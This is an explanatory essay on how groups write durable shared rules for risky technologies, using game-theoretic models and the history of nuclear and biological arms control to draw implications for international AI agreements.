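# Can groups write lasting, mutually beneficial rules for powerful technology? Historical cases and what they imply for AI

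## What makes shared rules hard to write and hard to keep

Since the 1940s, scientists, officials and governments have tried many times to write common rules for technologies that could do great good or great harm, from nuclear energy to genetic engineering to artificial intelligence. Some of those rules still shape behaviour decades later, while others had no lasting effect. Whether a group can write lasting rules that benefit its members became a pressing question for AI in the second half of 2026. In July, staff of rival AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. It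 asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Two months later, President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of what these would contain (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

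A rule-writing body is any group that drafts rules together, such as an appointed committee, a conference of scientists, a standards group, a citizens' panel or an assembly of states. Its rules are durable if they are still in force and still change behaviour after their authors have left and the technology has changed. Being in force isn't enough, because a treaty can stay on the books for fifty years without altering anyone's plans. Rules are mutually beneficial if every party to them is better off than it would be with no rules at all. Such rules can still hurt people who aren't parties to them, so those people's gains and losses need separate attention.

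Five questions make it possible to compare one attempt with another:

1. Who wrote the rules?
2. How did they decide: by majority, by some larger share, or only when nobody objected?
3. How did the parties check compliance? Verification covers all the means by which they find out whether others keep the rules, such as inspections, declarations and monitoring.
4. How could the parties revise the rules? A revision procedure is an agreed way of changing them without writing a new agreement.
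5. Who gained and who lost, including people whom nobody represented?

### Two problems that call for different rules

Suppose two states must each choose a format for radio distress signals. State A already has equipment for format 1 and state B for format 2, but a signal is useless unless both can read it. Each cell in the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
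|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination problem, in which everyone wants to follow the same rule once others do. If both states have settled on format 1, B would still rather have had format 2, but switching alone would cut B's payoff from 2 to 0. The states may quarrel for years over which format to adopt, but once they have adopted one, they need no inspectors because neither gains by breaking the rule.

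The prisoner's dilemma is a harder problem. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. When states face this dilemma, each chooses whether to keep or break a rule of restraint, such as a limit on a weapon.

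| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names and letters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses: the temptation to break the rule alone (T = 5), the reward for mutual restraint (R = 3), the punishment for mutual breach (P = 1) and the "sucker" payoff for keeping the rule alone (S = 0). If B keeps the rule, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the rule, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. B faces the same payoffs, so each does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

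*Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (Snidal, 1985) criticised scholars of international politics for treating the second table as the model of all cooperation. Negotiators who see a prisoner's dilemma in every dispute will spend effort policing rules that nobody wants to break. If they see only coordination, they will fail to police rules that some parties are tempted to break.

It isn't always obvious which table applies, because the payoffs depend partly on beliefs. Amodei expresses the fear of the sucker payoff when he argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, since beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian's explanation is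 that the desired lead depends less on measured capabilities than on how threatening China seems, which people often judge on poor evidence. If that is right, better information about a rival could make restraint easier even before anyone negotiates a treaty.

### Why cheating must come to light quickly

States usually face such a choice repeatedly, so a party can respond later to another's breach. The prospect of that response may be enough to keep everyone complying. The longer a breach can stay hidden, the more the parties must value future benefits for this to work.

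Suppose each party keeps the rule until it discovers a breach and from then on breaks the rule itself. Suppose also that a payoff in the next round is worth only d times the same payoff now, where d lies between 0 and 1. A party that always keeps the rule receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A party that cheats receives T for the k rounds before the others find out and P in every round after that. Its total is

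T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + P·d^k/(1 − d).

Keeping the rule pays when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a cheat gains in each round before discovery, and the denominator is how much less the cheat gets in each round after discovery than by cheating unnoticed. With the payoffs in the table, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. For parties with d = 0.9, honesty is the better choice if discovery takes six rounds, because 0.9^6 is about 0.53, but not if it takes seven, because 0.9^7 is about 0.48. The total payoff is 30 for honesty, 28.7 for cheating with a six-round delay, and 30.9 for cheating with a seven-round delay. For less patient parties, with d = 0.8, honesty is better only if the delay is three rounds or fewer.

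Verification makes k smaller. Without it, k may be so large that d^k is close to zero and even very patient parties have reason to cheat. This is one reason to expect monitoring in any rule that requires real sacrifice, and monitoring is among the design principles that Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lived local institutions. Parties can also change the payoffs, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries outside it.

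Restraint can last under this condition, but so can mutual breach from the first round, since nobody gains by being the only one to hold back. The threat also has to be believable, because early discovery does little to deter a breach that the honest parties would rather overlook than answer.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this problem to a pause in frontier AI between two rival countries. In its example, a country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other does not answer, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. A country no longer gains on average from cheating once the chance that its rival discovers the advance in time to answer it reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. This is the same ratio as in the repeated game, with a probability in place of d^k.

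The leading country has to discover a secret project and restart its own work before the follower catches up, and this gets harder as the pause goes on. In Gan's model, the leading country has 12 months to respond if the secret project begins at the start of the pause. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a project that began a year later would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow after a year. Faster detection costs more, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. On these numbers, a voluntary agreement lasts until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

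Gan assumed the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. More generally, a verification system of fixed speed gets weaker each year if the technology keeps advancing. Deterrence also falls far short of prevention, since at the 32% threshold a country that cheats anyway still gets away with it about 68% of the time.

Critics have objected that the temptation to break an AI agreement is too strong for any such agreement to be stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a partial answer. States that only monitor one another can still leave an agreement suddenly, but if the monitoring works, a state that leaves starts with little or no hidden lead and so has less to gain. Stability therefore depends heavily on whether monitoring can find hidden projects, which is a technical question that can't be settled by comparing payoffs.

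Patience can also make rules harder to write. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation as two linked phases: states first bargain over the terms, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they keep or break them. Caring about the future helps states keep the terms but can make it harder to agree on them, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms if they expect them to last. In the distress-signal example, when the states are patient (d = 0.9), format 1 for ever is worth 30 to state A and format 2 for ever is worth 20. A would rather go three rounds with no common format and then get format 1 than accept format 2 at once. When they are less patient (d = 0.5), the two are worth 6 and 4, and A would not wait even one round.

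### How many members have to agree

A rule-writing body needs a rule for its own decisions. It can require a simple majority, which is more than half of the members, or a supermajority, which is some larger share, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. Many international conferences work by consensus, meaning a decision passes only if no member formally objects. Consensus is a little easier to reach than a unanimous vote in favour because a member that dislikes a text can stay silent, but any member can still block the text.

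The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) as a trade-off between two costs. External costs are those a member expects to bear from other people's actions, including decisions that go against the member's interests. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of taking part and reaching agreement. In chapter 6, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they asked how each cost changes with K, the number of members out of N who must agree.

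External costs fall as K rises. If any one resident of a town can order street repairs at the common expense, residents will order too many, because each gets the full benefit of a smooth street and pays only a small share of the bill. Each additional person whose consent is required makes such decisions rarer, and at K = N external costs reach zero, since no member will agree to its own harm. Decision-making costs rise with K. When a rule needs only some of the members, the others can bypass anyone who makes outrageous demands. Near unanimity they have nobody else to turn to, so each member can try to charge the full value of the agreement for its consent. Buchanan and Tullock expected these costs to rise steeply, especially if one counts the good bargains that never get made. The best rule for a given kind of decision is the K that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

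A simple majority is therefore only one point on the curve, and nothing singles it out unless one of the costs bends suddenly at the halfway mark. The right threshold also rises with the damage a decision can do to those who lose the vote, which may be why states so often insist on consensus where their security is at stake.

Buchanan and Tullock's argument has limits that matter for technology. It assumes that members choose the voting rule without knowing which side they will be on later, and they said it has little relevance where one lasting coalition already holds a clear advantage. States that negotiate over weapons or AI usually know who is ahead. States can also refuse to join a treaty, so if a majority outvotes the country whose restraint matters most, that country may ignore the result. Finally, unanimity reduces external costs to zero only for members, so it does not protect people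 outside the group.

Unanimity is hard to reach in a large group, even when each member is very likely to agree. Suppose a conference has 128 members, and each independently has a 99% chance of accepting a given text. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.99^128, or about 28%. If the rules allowed up to three refusals, the same text would pass about 96% of the time.

Real members do not decide independently, so full agreement could be more or less likely than 28%. States often move with their allies. If the 128 members formed eight blocs of sixteen that always acted together, and each bloc accepted with probability 0.99, the chance of full agreement would be 92%. Drafters also revise a text to meet objections before members decide on it. But the monopoly problem makes agreement less likely, because once members know that the group needs every one of them, a member that would happily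 accept has a reason to pretend otherwise. The 28% is best read as a warning that near-universal goodwill isn't enough, not as an estimate for any actual conference.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a difficulty that would remain even if everyone wanted to cooperate. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. In 1908, to use his example, it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that change becomes harder because people and institutions adjust to the technology, and because groups form that have an interest in its continuing and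 resist control.

The dilemma makes timing risky for a rule-writing body. Drafters who act early may ban something harmless or miss the real danger. If they wait, they will face companies, armies and customers with a great deal to lose. A good revision procedure makes the choice easier, because the body can act on what it knows and correct the rule later. But if every change needs consensus, each member regains a veto whenever the technology changes, and the rule can stay fixed while the thing it governs becomes something else. Easy revision is also risky, since a party that accepted one set of terms may later be bound by terms it would have refused.

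### Binding and voluntary rules

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, is voluntary, so unlike a binding rule it creates no legal obligation. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to disclosing the known risks of their models and building in ways to shut them down. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to each company's judgement. The declaration sets no penalty for signatories that fall short, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

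Voluntary rules are quicker to write, partly because a member that can ignore a text has less reason to block it. They may be enough to solve a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary promise does not reduce the temptation to cheat unless a member that breaks it would lose reputation or customers, or face penalties under a later law. Legal force alone does not solve that problem either, because a treaty without verification does not reduce k.

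It is hard to tell whether the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November will be easy to keep. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both sides had agreed to launch no major military operation without human involvement, and that this had nothing to do with their competition over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If each government wants a human in charge whatever the other does, both will more or less keep the promise without enforcement. But if autonomous machines would win battles by acting faster, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma, and each will want proof of the other's restraint. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

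## Nuclear weapons: a failed plan in 1946 and a partial treaty in 1968

The first attempt to write common rules for nuclear technology began while only the United States had the bomb. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states to propose ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States needed a plan to present to the commission, so a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to draft one. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company, and Charles Thomas and Harry Winne were vice presidents of Monsanto and General Electric.

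The board's five members toured the bomb plants, worked almost full time for seven weeks and finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that they had started far apart and ended in complete agreement. They believed that other people who studied the same facts might reach agreement too. But all five were American, and no Soviet scientist or official took part, though the plan could work only if the Soviet Union accepted it.

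### Why the board wanted ownership as well as inspection

The board unanimously judged that it would not be enough for states to renounce atomic bombs and admit inspectors as long as they kept their own mines and plants. Most of the steps in making fuel for a power station are also steps in making explosive for a bomb, so an inspector would often have to judge what the owner of a lawful plant intended to do with its product. A single diffusion plant, which separates out the uranium-235 that a bomb needs, would require about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. The board doubted that able scientists would want such dreary work. Those who took it would fall behind in their field and would have little chance of finding a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know about.

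The board worried even more about national rivalry. If each state ran its own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and the fear of being the only honest party would push it towards a secret programme.

The board proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and would mine and refine the ore. It would also run the plants that enriched uranium and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. States and companies would keep the safer activities, such as research reactors, medical isotopes and some power stations, with fuel leased from the Authority. Any unauthorised uranium mine would then break the rules, so inspectors would not need to prove what its owner meant to do with the ore. The Authority's engineers would do much of the inspection in the course of running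 plants and advising licensees. They would also keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous activities as the science changed.

A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, and the Authority would have no army to stop it. The board therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized its plants, the others would still have similar facilities. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, the consultants estimated that a state that seized a plant would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs. That year of warning was the main security the plan offered.

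Some of the technical assumptions were shaky. The Authority would lease out "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with a material that made it unusable in bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that this is not technically possible. That is right for plutonium, but uranium-235 diluted with enough ordinary uranium is useless for bombs until a government enriches it again. The board itself conceded that a state with enough skill and effort could remove a denaturant.

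The most sensitive question was when the United States would give up its bombs. The consultants' first draft said almost nothing about the order of steps because, as Wu recounts, they feared that writing distrust into the plan would make it look American. Acheson's committee insisted on including the steps. One member, Vannevar Bush, argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept a large army, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. In the final text, control began with raw materials, and the United States could keep making bombs until some later stage. The consultants assured readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway, which could also give the Soviets a good reason to refuse.

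### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch kept the Authority but added punishment. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed offences ranging from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work, and called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto such action in the Security Council, but Baruch insisted that no veto should protect an offender in atomic matters. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. Wu reports that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the sanctions, apparently because they thought them unworkable in the politics of the time.

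Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later by proposing the reverse order. States would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Committees would work out how to check compliance, and the Security Council would keep its veto. The Soviet position shifted slightly in November, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

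On 30 December 1946, the U.N. commission adopted a report that included Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote achieved nothing without the support of the Soviet Union, whose restraint mattered most after America's own and which could veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

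### Drafting, timing or conflict

The plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's veto clause, which is the easiest part to blame. Gromyko said in July that Moscow could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in their separate parts. Wu notes that in the second year of talks the negotiators could not even agree on what the "destruction" of a bomb meant. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic". The clause also achieved little because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, whatever the voting rule.

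Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, blamed the impasse on the order of the plan's steps. Zaidi and Dafoe quote his argument that the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with, its scientific progress and its uranium deposits. Baruch's plan required it to reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bases and decided later whether to continue. Baruch accused Wallace of misinformation or distortion, and Wallace said that Baruch's inflexibility had created the impasse, according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

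Wallace had a point, but Gromyko's sequence was just as lopsided, since the Americans would have destroyed their weapons before anyone had agreed how to check on the Soviets. A fairer schedule is hard to construct. Two sides can make concessions in small, matched steps when both have the same kind of thing to give up, such as missiles. In 1946 the United States would have given up bombs in exchange for Soviet secrets, which the Soviets could not take back once they had revealed them.

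Perhaps no text could have resolved the conflict. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center reports that forty years later Gromyko was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. In their account, the Truman administration had lost hope by mid-1946, and both governments kept negotiating largely for propaganda.

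The Soviet evidence is thinner than the American, and nobody ever tested Stalin with an offer he had much reason to like. Still, the conflict explains more than the other two accounts do. It explains why the order of steps was so hard to settle and why three years of redrafting changed so little. Better drafting might have made refusal more embarrassing for Moscow, but it probably wouldn't have produced a treaty.

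### The test ban of 1963

Later negotiators made more progress by seeking a narrower agreement. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Each could detect a test in the atmosphere from far away, because the wind carried radioactive debris across borders. A small underground test was much harder to identify, because it could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Western governments therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for about twenty visits a year to the Soviet Union, and by early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would be spies, offered no more than three.

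The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose that 100 unexplained tremors occur in a year and that inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. If one of the tremors is a secret test, they have a 3% chance of visiting it with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. Neither would do much to deter a single test. But if a country needs ten secret tests to develop a new weapon, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them is 27% with three inspections and 53% with seven. Real inspectors would do better than this because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. The two sides had also not settled details such as how large an area each team could search.

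In July 1963 the negotiators set underground tests aside and within two weeks agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty has no inspectors because each party could check the others' compliance from outside their borders.

The parties found the partial ban easy to keep partly because they could go on developing weapons underground, where most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place. France and China refused to sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. As fallout declined, so did public pressure for a complete ban. States did not finish writing one until 1996, and it still has not entered into force. But the partial ban helped people whom no negotiator represented, including those downwind of test sites in Nevada, Kazakhstan and the Pacific.

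### The bargain of 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union also shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. They jointly chaired an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, and in August 1967 they gave it identical drafts of a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other parties promise not to make or acquire one and to accept inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and every party undertakes to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament.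 Unlike the promise not to build weapons, which is precise and subject to inspection, the disarmament promise has no deadline and no inspectors.

States without nuclear weapons won some protection during the drafting. The superpowers wanted a treaty with no end date, but the final text provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long it should continue. It also allowed for a review every five years.

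In 1995 the parties had to decide how long to extend the treaty, and a simple majority would have been enough. More than 100 states had sponsored a proposal to extend it indefinitely, so the conference adopted the proposal without a vote. The decision was part of a package that included disarmament goals, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Extending the treaty indefinitely made it more secure, but states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse, and they have struggled to have the promises they received fulfilled. The 2015 review conference broke down over a proposed meeting on creating that Middle East zone (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

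The treaty's text is nearly impossible to change. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspection rules have still changed, because they are in separate agreements.

### How the safeguards work

The IAEA, which governments founded in 1957, reverses the advice of 1946. States own the mines and plants, and the Agency inspects. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, its safeguards work like this:

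1. The state declares all its nuclear material and gives the Agency the design of each plant that handles it.
2. The Agency and the state divide the plants into accounting areas, and operators record everything that enters or leaves each one.
3. Inspectors compare these records with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and take samples. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.
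4. They draw up a balance. The opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal the closing stock that they measure, and any difference is "material unaccounted for".
5. The Agency asks the state to explain discrepancies. If the answers don't satisfy it, the Agency's board can find the state in breach and report it to the Security Council.

The Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. It has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks. In a repeated game, such a short delay before detection makes cheating unattractive.

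The accounting gets less conclusive as plants get bigger. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium from used fuel each year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants have to rely on cameras, continuous monitoring and frequent partial checks, but they still cannot use the accounts alone to rule out a small diversion. This is largely why the 1946 board wanted an international body to run such plants.

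Iraq exposed a different weakness. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with far wider powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre that the Agency had been visiting all along, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq had even revived electromagnetic separation, a wartime American method that most experts thought obsolete. Barnard and colleagues had warned that inspectors would miss a factory whose principle they did not know, but the principle of this method had been public for decades and inspectors still missed it.

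In 1992 the Agency's board responded by reaffirming the Agency's right to inspect undeclared sites and asking states for plant designs earlier. In 1997 it approved a model for an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can sign with the Agency. A state that accepts one must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle and its production of key equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to collect dust that may contain traces of enriched uranium. They can therefore search for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones.

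The Agency gained these new powers without an amendment to the NPT, which helps explain how it got them within six years of the discovery in Iraq. But they apply only in states that agree to them. More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, while others, including Brazil and Egypt, have not.

### Does the treaty deserve the credit?

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 2026 there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT, and North Korea joined and then left. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. No state has acquired a nuclear weapon while it was indisputably a party to the treaty, although Iraq and Libya both tried.

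Kennedy's numbers are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. He was warning of what might happen if diplomacy failed, and forecasters at the time often assumed that countries able to build a bomb would want one. States that never wanted nuclear weapons had little to lose by signing, so the treaty's long membership list is weaker evidence of its effect than it seems.

A more serious objection is that deterrence and alliances deserve the credit. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs, but the United States promised to defend them with its own. When American officials discovered in the 1970s that South Korea and Taiwan were working on nuclear weapons, they used both countries' dependence on American protection to stop the work. On this view, American power had already produced the restraint that the treaty recorded.

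Alliances clearly did a lot to limit the spread of the bomb, but they do not explain every case. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance and had done serious weapons research, gave up the option and signed the treaty in 1968. A country may also be content without the bomb only if it knows that its neighbours have none, which it can learn at least in part from inspectors but not from an ally's promise. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure, and from then on both inspectors and its ally watched it. It seems most likely that security guarantees reduced the demand for bombs, and that the treaty made restraint easier to see and harder to reverse quietly, but how to divide the credit between them remains uncertain. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, also credits the NPT with a central role in preventing the spread of the bomb, but finds progress on disarmament far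 harder to achieve.

North Korea shows the limits of inspection. It joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992, and their samples soon suggested that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it announced that it would withdraw, then suspended the withdrawal. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for about eight years. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, so a state can build up nuclear expertise as a member and then leave. The inspectors had found the problem early, but the other parties had no response that was both strong enough to stop North Korea and safe enough to use.

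### Unequal terms and stalled disarmament

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from steps each took alone. The cuts became possible once the two arsenals were roughly equal, one of the conditions Zaidi and Dafoe list as missing in 1946.

The last of those agreements, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to eighteen inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty permitted a single extension, which the parties had already used, so it expired on 5 February 2026. The two largest arsenals now have no agreed legal limit. Flatoff and Kimball report that Russia proposed that both sides respect the old limits for another year while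 they explore a new agreement. The United States wants talks that include China. China says it has no interest in such talks because it thinks the United States, which it describes as the holder of the largest arsenal, is shifting its own responsibility onto others.

States without nuclear weapons have grown increasingly impatient with this. In 2017, 122 of them voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Their main platform within the NPT is the review conference held every five years, which by custom adopts its final document by consensus. The last conference to agree on one was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

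The 2026 conference met in New York for four weeks and was the third in a row to fail. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid a last-minute collapse by circulating a draft early and cutting it from thirteen pages to eight. In the end he did not put the text forward because he saw no consensus. A very important reason, he said, was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping a reference to Iran and that Iran refused to accept it.

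Even an agreed document would have done little for disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The remaining text called for "constructive dialogue" but included no obligation to resume arms control negotiations.

The failure did not suspend anyone's obligations, and the parties will next hold a review conference in 2031. But the United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards, and Iran's complaint about the attacks concerned the treaty's central bargain. Many other governments were more concerned that the Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. When a state without nuclear weapons admits inspectors, the inspectors' reports can reassure its neighbours, but they can also help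 to make the case against it, and their presence does not protect its plants from attack.

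## Biological and chemical weapons: two bans, one with inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons but bans them for all its other parties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 require every party to give up the weapons they cover and destroy its stocks. The two conventions differ most in verification, since only the chemical one has an inspectorate, which is based in The Hague.

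Both bans build on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a one-page agreement written after gas killed about 100,000 people in the First World War. Its parties promised not to use chemical or "bacteriological" weapons against one another, but could still make and stockpile them. The promise worked like a contract, as Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Once one side used gas, the other could reply in kind, and the promise did not cover colonies, insurgents or states that had not joined. In effect, the protocol banned first use, and fear of retaliation enforced the ban. Britain and Germany held gas throughout the Second World War, but neither used it in battle against the other. Italy attacked Ethiopia with mustard gas in 1935 and 1936, when Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with.

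### The treaty of 1972 and the Soviet breach

Diplomats long treated the two weapons as one subject. In July 1969 Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted a single treaty for both. The United States sided with Britain, reasoning that biological weapons posed an easier problem, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the biological convention. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and kept them to deter others, so they would not give them up without reliable proof that everyone else had done the same.

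In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally and ordered plans for disposing of the American stocks, before any other state had promised anything. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons in March 1971, and by August the two superpowers had submitted identical drafts. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the treaty a "sham".

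The convention bars its parties from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as vaccine research, justifies both the type and the amount. Because this definition depends on purpose rather than a list, it covers even organisms that nobody had made in 1972. But an inspector would therefore have to judge what a laboratory's owner intended, the same difficulty that had worried the American consultants on atomic energy in 1946.

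But the convention provided for no inspectors. A party that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, the treaty's three official custodians, could each veto any action. James Revill, in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), quotes a British ambassador who said in 1968 that an effective system of verification was "beyond the wit of man" to devise. American officials also doubted that the weapons were of much use to a powerful state. If they were right, a state that cheated would gain little, and there would be little need to catch it. Nixon's decision to disarm unilaterally suggests that Washington believed this.

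The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons despite the ban. Around 1973 its leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of outwardly civilian institutes that worked on these weapons. At its height the whole Soviet programme employed perhaps 60,000 people, and it prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director before he emigrated in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

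In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States raised the outbreak at the treaty's first review conference in 1980 but had no right to send inspectors. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and sheep and cattle had died along the same line up to 50 km away.

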